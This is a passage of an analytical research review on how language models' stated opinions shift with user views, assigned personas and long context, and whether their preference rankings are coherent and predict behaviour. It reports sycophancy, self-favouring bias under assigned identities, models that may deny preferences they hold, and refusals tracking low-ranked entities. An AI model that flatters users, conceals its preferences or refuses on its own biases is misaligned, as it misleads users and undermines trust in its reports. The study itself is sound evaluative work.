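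Such shifts make a model inconsistent across users without making it unpredictable. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 80% of users who favour a policy and 20% of those who oppose it, and the two groups are the same size. Its answers to two randomly chosen users then agree only half the time, as often as chance. Yet a forecaster who knows which side a user is on can predict the answer correctly 80% of the time. Kimi's contrary reaction to opinions is as predictable as ordinary sycophancy to a forecaster who has seen it before.

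The group label may, however, have prompted role-play rather than sycophancy. The prompt asked for an analysis "for a user whose background is provided below" and told the model not to mention that background. A model could reasonably take this as a request to write what such a person would think. When users labelled as Committed Conservatives argued for the left, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points, whereas a sycophantic model would have followed the user's own words. Fu and colleagues also noticed that one label, "Faith and Flag Conservatives", led some models to describe the group instead of speaking as a member of it, which suggests that other labels did produce role-play.

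The scores are approximate. The judges' average score correlated with human ratings at 0.63 on 100 answers to prompts with both a label and an opinion.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) avoids the problem of labels by comparing each model with itself. Seven models first judged opinions independently and then responded to users who held them. Llama moved to partial agreement in 46.8% of the cases where it had disagreed, and to full agreement in 39.5% of those where it had partly agreed. GPT-5 often stopped taking a position instead, in 17.6% of the cases where it had disagreed and 23.5% of those where it had partly agreed. A test that counted only agreement would miss these cases, even though the user no longer hears the model's objection.

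The form of the user's message also affects sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and even more so when the message was in the first person.

### Yielding or changing a view for a good reason

A user's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer if the user is likely to know something. Suppose people with a certain level of expertise are right about yes-or-no questions with probability q. If one of them says "yes", the log-odds of "yes" should rise by

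ln(q / (1 − q))

The natural log of the odds of being right is 0 for someone who is guessing, 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time and 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time. A model that weighs evidence should therefore change its view more when an expert disagrees with it than when a beginner does.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's wrong answer to a factual question 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced made a difference of no more than 4.4% in any model. A model might reasonably discount a claim of expertise, since anyone can make one, but a model that does so has little reason to adopt the user's wrong answer.

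Questions of opinion have no q, so they need another test. One solution is to give a model the same arguments twice and change only the side the user is on:

sycophantic effect = P(support, given the arguments and a user in favour) − P(support, given the same arguments and a user against)

The effect is 0 for a model that responds only to the arguments, however far they move it. Sharma and colleagues used this design when they asked chatbots for feedback on arguments and poems. They kept the text the same and varied whether the user said "I really like" or "I really dislike" it. The feedback was more positive when users said they liked the text and more negative when they said they disliked it. The political statements that Fu and colleagues used don't separate the user's view from the arguments, because each one both revealed a side and argued for it. Part of Llama's 10.3-point gap could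 therefore be a response to the argument, although the statements drew only on facts already in the news item.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead decided in advance which claims deserved agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages tailored to fictional users and labelled each claim as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The automatic grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

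In one test, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, averaged over 14 models. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. These users were fictional, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports a similar tendency with real participants, who rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views.

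A profile might work by changing what a model assumes about the user. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents that portrayed chatbot users either as helpful to others or as exploitative. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users more often assumed that a user wanted validation, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. This suggests that assuming a user wants agreement is not enough to make a model agree.

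*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a user's opinion affects the model's internal state several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. This makes it less likely that the model first retrieves an unbiased answer and then changes it to agree with the user.

### Answering as somebody else

Researchers often ask a model to answer as a member of some group, hoping it can stand in for survey respondents. Khan and colleagues tried this with 15 countries, using the five models and 180 survey questions from their format experiments. They measured the distance between each model's answers and the national averages, then divided it by the average distance between two countries. A ratio below 1 would mean the model's answers were closer to the national averages than two countries' answers typically are to each other.

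The ratio was 6.14 with an ordinary instruction to adopt a country's perspective and 1.94 with a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions, using examples of real answers. The best single model still had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. Khan and colleagues conclude that people in another country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model prompted to represent it.

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If the standard deviation of 0.114 between countries applies to each question, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance 6.14 times as large is almost the whole scale, so the models would have to give the opposite extreme answer on nearly every question. The second figure is more plausible, since it corresponds to about 0.31, or about one step on a four-point scale. Some of that distance could come from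 rounding, because models had to pick whole steps while national averages can fall between them. But rounding alone would produce a ratio of only about 0.6, so the models did misjudge the publics they were supposed to represent. The ratio doesn't show whether their answers moved in the right direction when the country changed.

A role can also affect answers that it should leave alone. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models to simulate a user who liked or avoided risk, and then asked which of two phone cases the user would choose, one bright orange and one grey. They measured the change in the choice, which for two options is

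change = |P(orange, given a risk-seeking user) − P(orange, given a risk-averse user)|

When the prompt mentioned only risk, the choice of colour also changed, which is understandable because the model had no other information. The researchers then added to the prompt that the user had no consistent preference about colour. In five open models, between 37.7% and 76.3% of the 477 test cases still changed by more than 0.15. When the prompt instead gave the user a definite preference for one kind of colour, at most 3.6% did. The tests also covered other pairs of traits, such as patience and a preference for sounds.

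The models often reported correctly that the user had no preference, but their choice still depended on risk. Measurements inside the models suggest why. The risk description shifted the log-odds of a colour by 2.95 to 9.85, and a statement of indifference did nothing to counter that shift. A definite colour preference moved the log-odds by 6.2 to 37.1, enough that the risk description could barely change the answer. When the researchers stopped the models from using the risk description while comparing colours, the unwanted change fell by 72% to 88%. But blocking that route completely also removed nearly all of the description's intended effect on questions about risk.

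The direction of these failures was almost perfectly predictable. In 1,240 comparisons, the choice changed noticeably both with and without the statement of indifference, and in 1,237 of them it changed the same way. In research that uses simulated people, this is worse than random error because averaging over more cases will not remove it. In a simulated choice between two investment funds, swapping irrelevant brochure colours changed the estimated effect of risk preference from 95.0 to 69.5 percentage points.

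### Favouring whichever model the prompt names

The assigned role can be another language model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) asked chatbots to write one of two model names beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The table shows how often GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini by pairing GPT with the pleasant words and Gemini with the unpleasant ones.

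| Setting | Answers favouring GPT |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% |
| API, no identity given | 52.7% |
| API, "You are ChatGPT" | 94.3% |
| API, told it is Gemini | 0.2% |

GPT-4o had no measurable preference without the website's hidden instructions, and one line of text was enough to create or reverse one. The effect was less extreme in Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose preference for itself over GPT fell from 98.9% to 55.6%, close to an even split, when the prompt called it ChatGPT. Models even favoured "Kingo", an invented name, when the prompt gave them that identity.

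The preference carried over to more realistic judgements, though the differences were small. On a 7-point scale, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 5.17 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. GPT-4o and Gemini were given 24 such tests, covering job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. In 20 of them, the model significantly favoured the option linked to its assigned identity.

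Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect. That argument isn't conclusive, since a model told to be neutral could still be playing its assigned role, and it could have learned from human writing that speakers tend to think well of themselves. In a further experiment, models with no assigned identity paired "me" with pleasant words, which fits either explanation.

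Assigning a model a political role doesn't stop the user from influencing it either. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, telling five models to answer as a left-wing, centrist or right-wing person changed their starting positions, but the assigned role explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's opinion or group label then moved them.

### What builds up in a conversation

A model's answers can also drift when it isn't trying to please a user or play a role. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them do something else, and then repeated the question. In one condition, two models debated the question for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers about moral dilemmas and whether to help with unsafe requests, compared with 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the other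 model used facts to persuade it, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Most of the change in stated views came in the early rounds.

Reading is a better test of drift than debate, because debate is meant to persuade and a model that changes its view there may be responding to a good argument. Models answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The changes were smaller when models searched for material themselves and wrote a report, with GPT-5 changing 1.7% of its answers.

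Some of these answers might have changed even if the models had read nothing, and the percentages for reading are not adjusted for this. When Wightman and colleagues repeated a question to GPT-5.2, a later version, it departed from its most frequent answer 13.4% of the time, although most of their questions had more than two options.

The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. GPT-5 gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the questions at the start. That share rose by 7.2 points after reading conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones, a difference of 8.6 points. For Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was 9.0. Random changes should affect both conditions alike, so they are unlikely to explain these gaps. Someone who knew what a model had been reading could therefore predict which way its answers would move overall, but would still be unsure which individual answers would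 change.

The shift doesn't seem to depend on particular facts. Geng and colleagues took a few of the texts and removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, whether or not those sentences were included. The experiment covered only ten topics, but it suggests that the general slant of a long text can matter more than what it says about the question.

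The length of a conversation alone appears to have little effect on inappropriate agreement. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics reduced it by 1.5 percentage points. The same amount of text raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points when it included a user's personal conversations, even if they belonged to a different user. A long conversation can also weaken the effect of earlier information. The effect of a user profile fell from 7.0 points to 3.9 when the science and mathematics came between the profile and the question.

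A model's views may drift because it slips out of its usual assistant persona. In 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed an "Assistant axis", an internal direction along which researchers can track and limit this movement. When Kumar and colleagues limited it in the models they had trained on descriptions of users, the differences in what those models said about people largely remained. Those differences came from training rather than a long conversation, but they show that a model's stated views can change while it stays in the assistant persona.

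Instructions given at the start of a conversation can reduce drift but don't reliably prevent it. Ren and colleagues told eight commercial models to apply a simulated user's risk preference only where it was relevant, and to make ordinary choices otherwise. Over ten turns, the instruction reduced unwanted changes in every model, but only three kept them within the researchers' limit at every measured turn while still following the intended risk preference.

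## Whether stated preferences form a coherent ranking

The tests described so far mostly compare a model's answers to one question or a few related ones. A test from decision theory, the study of rational choice, checks whether all of a model's choices could come from a single ranking. It works even when the options are unrelated, such as a kayak and a carbon tax.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stated preferences of 23 language models form a coherent ranking, and found that those of the more capable models came closer to doing so. They concluded that AI systems already have value systems of their own. They also calculated "exchange rates" between human lives and estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten people from the United States for one from Japan.

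### Completeness, transitivity and cycles

A ranking that allows ties must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When preferences over a list of outcomes meet both conditions, each outcome can have a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Only the order of these numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same ranking as 1, 2 and 300.

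A preference cycle breaks transitivity. Suppose a model chooses a pay rise over a longer holiday, the holiday over a shorter commute, and the commute over the pay rise. The utilities would have to satisfy

U(pay rise) > U(holiday) > U(commute) > U(pay rise)

which is impossible. Three choices between three outcomes can come out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles, so a model that flipped a coin each time would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

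Completeness is harder to test with a forced choice, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" produces a choice for every pair, even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues used a rough substitute, decisiveness, which is how strongly a model's repeated answers favoured one outcome over the other. They note that a model could be decisive and still have incoherent preferences.

### From choices to utilities

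Since a model may choose x over y in some runs and y over x in others, Mazeika and colleagues needed a way to turn frequencies into utilities. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, which gives

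P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below k. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 1/√1, or 1. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. With variances of 2 instead of 0.5, the same gap between the means would give only 69%.

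The formula also predicts the results of untested comparisons. Suppose the model chooses y over a third outcome, z, 84% of the time, and z also has a variance of 0.5. Then z must have a mean of −1, and the model should choose x over z in 98% of runs. If it instead chose z over x most of the time, no set of means could reproduce all three results, because the formula always gives the outcome with the higher mean a probability above 50%. Good predictions for untested pairs are therefore evidence that a single scale describes the choices.

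### The study of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed the model two at a time, described them as observations about the state of the world, and told it to say which implied state it would prefer, using only "A" or "B". They presented each pair 20 times at a temperature of 1, ten times in each order.

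The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test. The researchers' default formula selects about 9,000, favouring pairs whose utilities looked similar and outcomes that had been compared few times so far. The researchers then used the fitted utilities to predict which option a model would choose more often in pairs left out of the fitting.

In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a program that answers "A" or "B" at random:

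| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the more frequent choice | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Log probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

As with the consistency ratio, the random program scores above 50% on the first measure by chance alone, but no better than guessing on the second.

The paper reports that the probability of a cycle falls below 1% in the largest models, but it gives the figures as logarithms without stating the base. GPT-4o's −1.61 would mean cycles in about 2.5% of triples in base 10, or 20% with natural logarithms. Base 10 is more plausible because it puts the random program at 33%, fairly close to the expected 25%, while natural logarithms put it at 62%. GPT-4o would then produce cycles much less often than chance, though still in more than 1% of triples.

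The fitted utilities tended to be more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). Mazeika and colleagues describe this as coherence emerging "with scale", but MMLU measures capability, which depends on training as well as size.

### From a good fit to a value system

The argument that these models have value systems needs three premises:

1. A model's choices fit a single scale of utilities.
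2. The fit comes from the model's answers and not from the method.
3. Choices that fit a single scale this well amount to a system of values.

Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject the conclusion, because a ranking might represent something other than values. The exchange rates also depend on the distances between utilities, so they could be wrong even if the outcomes were ranked correctly.

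### Does one scale fit the choices?

There is good evidence that a single scale fits models' choices between simple pairs of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which mainly tests whether preference rankings affect behaviour, fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

These accuracy scores measure only whether the utilities predict which option the model chooses more often. If the utilities predict that a model will choose x in 60% of runs and it does so in 95%, the prediction counts as correct. An accuracy of 92% is therefore strong evidence about the order of the outcomes but much weaker evidence about how far apart their utilities are.

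A model can also have transitive preferences that make little sense. If it preferred receiving $600 to receiving $800, the fitting procedure would give $600 the higher utility, and there might be no cycle. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) looks for such problems using "ladders", series of statements that differ by degrees. A ladder might describe increasingly generous donations to the same charity. The paper compares each step with the same 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, the share of comparisons that a step wins should change steadily in one direction along the ladder.

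Based on tests of 100 ladders, the paper concludes that current models are less coherent than earlier work had claimed and reports that reasoning contributes more to coherence than model scale does. These findings are consistent with the high accuracy on held-out pairs because the two tests measure different things. A Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own number and doesn't require similar outcomes to have sensibly related numbers. The ladders test whether someone who understood the underlying value could predict the language model's preferences in new cases.

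### Could the method produce the fit?

The comparison with random answers shows that the fitting procedure does not find a ranking in just any data. But a model without preferences can also answer non-randomly, for example by favouring a particular answer letter, as several models did in earlier studies. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options to remove this bias.

A model that always answers "A" chooses x in all ten runs when x is listed first and y in all ten when y is listed first, so it chooses x in 50% of runs overall. The Thurstonian formula gives 50% only if the mean utilities of x and y are equal, so the model appears indifferent between them.

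A model that answered "A" to every pair would not look coherent after its answers were averaged over both orders of the options. All 500 outcomes would have the same utility, and the average share of the more frequent choice would be 50%, lower than for random answers. GPT-4o's average of 90.3% shows that the content of the options determined most of its choices. The averaging matters mainly for pairs where neither outcome is clearly preferred.

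When a model picks the same letter whichever order two options appear in, Mazeika and colleagues argue that it is using a learned strategy for expressing indifference when it has to choose. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They also found that averaging over both orders made the utilities predict held-out choices much better across a wide range of models.

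A bias towards one answer letter would explain both results equally well. It would decide the answer only when the model's preference between the outcomes was weak, and removing it would improve the fit. But a model that appears nearly indifferent might still prefer one outcome, because a strong letter bias can hide that preference when answers are averaged over the option orders.

Testing more prices would help check the claim that GPT-4o is indifferent. A chooser who is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,500 to the car. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and also at $3,500, both sums would count as equal in value to the car under this method, although the model would presumably choose $3,500 over $3,000. That pattern would suggest a bias toward the letter "A" or an incomplete ranking, in which the model has no settled way of comparing cars with money.

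### Exchange rates between lives

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives in each option. They fitted utilities as before and then drew a curve through the results for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, b is the utility of one person from that country, and the slope a determines how quickly utility rises with the number of people. The researchers report that this curve often fits very well, and they left out cases where it did not. Two groups are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If the slope is the same for both countries, the number of Americans who are worth one Japanese person is

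exchange rate = exp( [b(Japan) − b(United States)] / a )

GPT-4o's rate was about 10. In another comparison, its answers valued one atheist life the same as roughly ten Christian lives. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, a forum post by Arctotherium that applies a similar method to later models, summarises GPT-4o's original ranking as having Nigerians at the top and Americans at the bottom, with a factor of roughly 20 between them.

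A large exchange rate can come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to numbers, because the formula divides by a. The table shows three imaginary models with the same lean towards the Japanese person. All variances are 0.5, and the two values of b differ by 0.46.

| Slope a | Chooses one person from Japan over one from the US | Chooses ten people over one from the same country | Exchange rate |
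|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 68% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 59% | about 100 |

All three models choose between two individuals in the same way, yet their exchange rates differ by a factor of more than 60. The model with a rate of 100 stands out mainly because its choices depend so little on whether one person or ten survive. A model with a slope of 1 could also have a rate of 10, but only if it chose the Japanese person about 99% of the time. The exchange rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a reader also needs to know the slope.

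The wording of the prompt is another problem, because the options describe observations and the model has to say which implied state of the world it would prefer. Suppose one option is that 100 people in Norway survived a famine. This is good news about the survivors but also implies a famine in Norway. Someone who valued all lives equally might prefer to hear about 100 survivors in a country where a famine was already under way. Wording that revealed less about the country would reduce this effect, but preferring one piece of news to another would still differ from deciding whom to save.

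Mazeika and colleagues accept part of this point in the limitations section of the NeurIPS version. They write that each outcome describes a change from an unstated baseline, which may differ between models. For instance, if a model's baseline already includes a cure for cancer, the model may assign little utility to news of one. They report that this causes little distortion in practice.

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also remained highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, placed them after long passages of software code or relabelled the options. This is good evidence that the order of outcomes is stable under such superficial changes. It is weaker evidence that the exchange rates are stable, because utilities can be highly correlated even if the gaps between them change in size. If rewording halved the gap between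 two countries and left the slope unchanged, an exchange rate of 10 would fall to about 3, while the order of the countries stayed the same.

Software code is also an easy test of context because it is unrelated to the choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests contexts in which a company might deploy the model, and finds that changing the context shifts the ranking of countries. The paper also proposes a remedy for unstated baselines, which is to include "no change" among the outcomes and fix its utility at zero in every context. Researchers can then see whether an outcome counts as better or worse than no change.

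Exchange rates may also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. A comment on *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates* quotes a reply in which Mazeika wrote that adding reasoning brings the rates "much closer to 1". He compared the two sets of results to "system 1" and "system 2", psychologists' terms for fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking. The commenter goes too far in inferring that the effect disappears in reasoning models, since "closer to 1" allows for some difference and Mazeika was describing results he planned to add to the paper. Still, many current models reason by default, so the GPT-4o figures may be a poor guide to the answers their users receive.

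### Adding a neutral option

A forced choice does not let a model answer that two lives are worth the same. To test how much this mattered, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving the life of a person from one country and a person from another, using the same 11 countries on two scales. One scale had four points, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". The other added a midpoint, "No preference". The researchers ran every pair of countries three times in each order, at the same temperature as the original study.

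On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale included a fifth point, "No preference", the model chose it in 100% of the comparisons. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced answers are largely a product of the question format and that researchers should not treat them as evidence of deep biases in the model.

Both sets of answers could come from the same utilities. Suppose a model chooses one person over another 68% of the time when it has to choose, as in the table of exchange rates. If it could also answer "no preference", and did so whenever the two utilities it drew differed by less than 3, it would give that answer 99.4% of the time. A neutral option can therefore hide a weak preference, and a forced choice can exaggerate its importance. The experiment is still good evidence against a strong preference between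 countries, which should have produced at least a few answers other than the neutral one.

The experiment also covers only one model, which has since been replaced by newer ones, and always compares one person with one person. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country, while the exchange rates come from curves fitted to different numbers of people. Their four-point results therefore reproduce the finding that GPT-4o ranks countries unequally, but they don't test the claim that it would trade ten lives for one.

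A version with unequal numbers would be more informative. A model that values all lives equally should choose ten people from one country over one person from another. If it still answered "No preference", that would look more like a refusal to compare lives than a judgement that they are equally valuable.

A defender of the exchange rates could also reply that models are trained to give neutral answers. Companies have obvious reasons to train their models to say that all lives matter equally, and a model might learn to say so while its other choices still favour some groups. Mazeika and colleagues similarly write that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's population to another's if asked outright.

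This reply is reasonable, but it applies to both formats. The forced answers also come from a post-trained model, and a model that must pick a country may rely on associations that would not affect a freer answer. Neither format is inherently better at showing what the model "really" prefers. The format that allows a neutral answer has the practical advantage of being closer to ordinary use, since a user who asks which of two lives is worth more will usually leave the model free to say that they are equal.

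### Whether a good fit amounts to values

Many rankings pass tests of coherence without expressing values. A program that always chose the longer of two texts would produce no cycles. A language model asked which of two cities lies further north should produce an almost perfect ranking, but that ranking would reflect its knowledge of geography. Similarly, a model in the study of 500 outcomes might have learned how good most people would consider each outcome. Its choices would then form a coherent ranking because people broadly agree, for example, that a fall in poverty is better than an asteroid impact.

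Mazeika and colleagues found something that fits this explanation. The utilities of more capable models were more similar to one another, even when different companies had made the models. They suggest that the models' overlapping training data may be the cause. In their view, this is still more than a bias copied from the data, because the utilities have a structure that biases lack. They offer four kinds of evidence for such a structure:

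- **Lotteries:** a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. More capable models came closer to this rule, including when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves.
- **Means and ends:** in 20 short scenarios, such as one where working hard makes promotion more likely, the utility of an action tended to reflect its likely results. The pattern broke down when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
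- **Free answers:** when asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the one with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.
- **Internal states:** a simple statistical model could estimate an outcome's utility from the numbers inside a large language model as it processed the description. In small models, this worked little better than chance.

The lottery results are particularly useful because they test the distances between utilities as well as their order. Together, the four findings make it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of the A-or-B format. They are weaker evidence that it expresses the model's own values. People also care about probabilities and consequences, so a model that predicted human judgements well would show the same patterns. It would also need an internal record of how good each outcome was, just as a model ranking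 cities from north to south would need a record of latitude. The free answers show that the ranking holds when the question is asked another way, though up to two fifths of them named a different option, and none of them had consequences.

Other experiments in the same paper show that one model can produce several rankings. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was one American politician at a time and fitted utilities to its choices in each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A model can thus produce an organised set of preferences for a role and stop producing it as soon as the prompt changes. The ranking it gives without an assigned role might likewise belong to the assistant persona. Most users interact with that persona, so its ranking could still matter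 a great deal.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's ranking through training. They had a language model simulate small panels of American citizens, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the panels' answers to about 10,000 questions. On new questions, the model's agreement with the panels' majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers present this as a way to give AI systems better values, but a test based on "A" or "B" answers cannot show whether the model's values changed or it only learned to predict how the panels would answer.

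## Whether stated views predict what a model does

A model that picks "A" or "B" in a questionnaire about famines and carbon taxes never has to act on its answer. But companies now let models issue refunds, grade other models' work and advise people on where to send money. Anyone relying on these models would want to know whether their questionnaire answers predict how they will behave in such tasks. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that questionnaires can help anticipate a model's behaviour with little effort before it goes into use, provided that self-reports and behaviour are connected.

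Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do when the choice has consequences. The two often differ in people. In language models, this mismatch is called the stated-revealed gap, and its apparent size depends heavily on what researchers count as an action.

### How close a test comes to action

| Test | What the model does | What follows from the answer |
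|---|---|---|
| Abstract comparison | Chooses between honesty and privacy | Nothing |
| Described dilemma | Chooses an action in a story | Nothing |
| Advice or refusal | Recommends a recipient for a donation, or declines to | The user may act on it |
| Performed choice | Picks one of two tasks, then carries it out | The model produces one piece of work instead of another |
| Effort | Works towards an outcome it ranked high or low | The work may be better or worse |

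Many tests of "revealed" preferences use described dilemmas, so they compare a model's answers to one set of questions with its answers to another. For example, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models whether sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It then told them that they controlled a trolley heading for five people and asked whether to divert it towards one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the second question is still hypothetical, which is a fair objection to calling the preference "revealed". It is still useful to know when a model's general principle fails to predict its answer to a specific case, but this is inconsistency between answers to related questions.

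Some of the prompts in that study also have problems. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, criticizes one that cast the model as Peter, an attractive man with an income of $80,000, and another that made it choose a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer and treated the choice as a sign of gender bias. A model playing Peter may answer as Peter would instead of giving its own view. A second benchmark from 2025, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* by Shen, Clark and Mitra, compares models' stated values with the actions they choose in light of those values. Wang and colleagues cite it as finding a substantial gap.

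### Neutral answers and the size of the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the gap between a model's stated and revealed values depends on which answers it is allowed to give. The study compared 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which an earlier team had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model chose between pairs of values in the abstract, which gave its stated ranking, and between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, which gave its revealed ranking. A language model had written the dilemmas by expanding short questions, such as whether to lie to save a sick child. The study measured the gap by the rank correlation between the two rankings.

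When both the stated questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the correlation between the value rankings they produced varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the stated questions also offered "equal preference" and "depends" but the dilemmas still forced a choice. With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in twenty, so chance could explain the 0.2 but not plausibly the 0.7.

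The likely reason is that the neutral options kept weak preferences out of the ranking. In a forced choice, a 51% preference for privacy over creativity had counted as a full win, because Mahajan and colleagues recorded only the model's most likely answer. Models chose neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, and the researchers built the ranking from only the rest. With this setup, more capable models also had higher correlations (0.58 across 16 models). This pattern was absent when both parts forced a choice.

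When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. This does not mean that the models acted against their stated values, because neutral answers leave few comparisons for ranking the values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model answers neutrally to 90% of them, 12 pairs are left, and each value appears in an average of 1.5. A value that won its only comparison would rank above one that won three out of four. Neutral answers to the dilemmas similarly leave fewer comparisons for the revealed ranking, until both rankings are mostly noise.

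Excluding neutral answers also discards cases where a model's general and specific answers agree. Suppose a model answers "depends" when asked whether honesty matters more than privacy, and "depends" again when a story sets one against the other. Its general answer correctly predicted its specific one, but neither is counted. A fairer measure would count "depends" as an answer and check how much more often the general and specific answers agree than they would by chance. Mahajan and colleagues themselves conclude that such tests should model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

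An agent deciding whether to issue a refund can't answer "depends", because waiting is also a decision. That is a reason to prefer forced choices when measuring a model's revealed values, even though they are a poor way to collect its stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas, which should help if the only problem is that the model fails to recall its values while reading them. A few small models became somewhat more consistent, but many became less so, and the Claude models became less consistent every time. They cite an earlier study in which this kind of reminder improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so a ranking of sixteen values may be too long to apply.

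### Advice and refusals

Advice is closer to action because a user may follow it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models. They chose 72 entities that could receive donations and asked each model which it preferred in all 2,556 pairs. They converted the answers into Elo scores, a type of rating from chess that rises more after a win against a highly rated opponent. In separate queries, the models advised a user which of two entities to donate to.

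The advice closely matched the preferences, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are less surprising than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and both asked for a choice between the same two names. A model that had only learned which organisations have a good reputation would answer both the same way. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which the researchers admit may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. The result still matters for users, since someone asking for neutral advice would receive the model's own ranking presented as advice.

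The link between stated rankings and refusals is harder to explain as models answering the same question twice. Slama and colleagues reran the donation queries without the prompting techniques that discourage refusals and counted the attempts needed to get a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the queries involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Pairing two low-ranked entities produced more refusals than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing, so the stated rankings predict behavior other than answers to preference questions.

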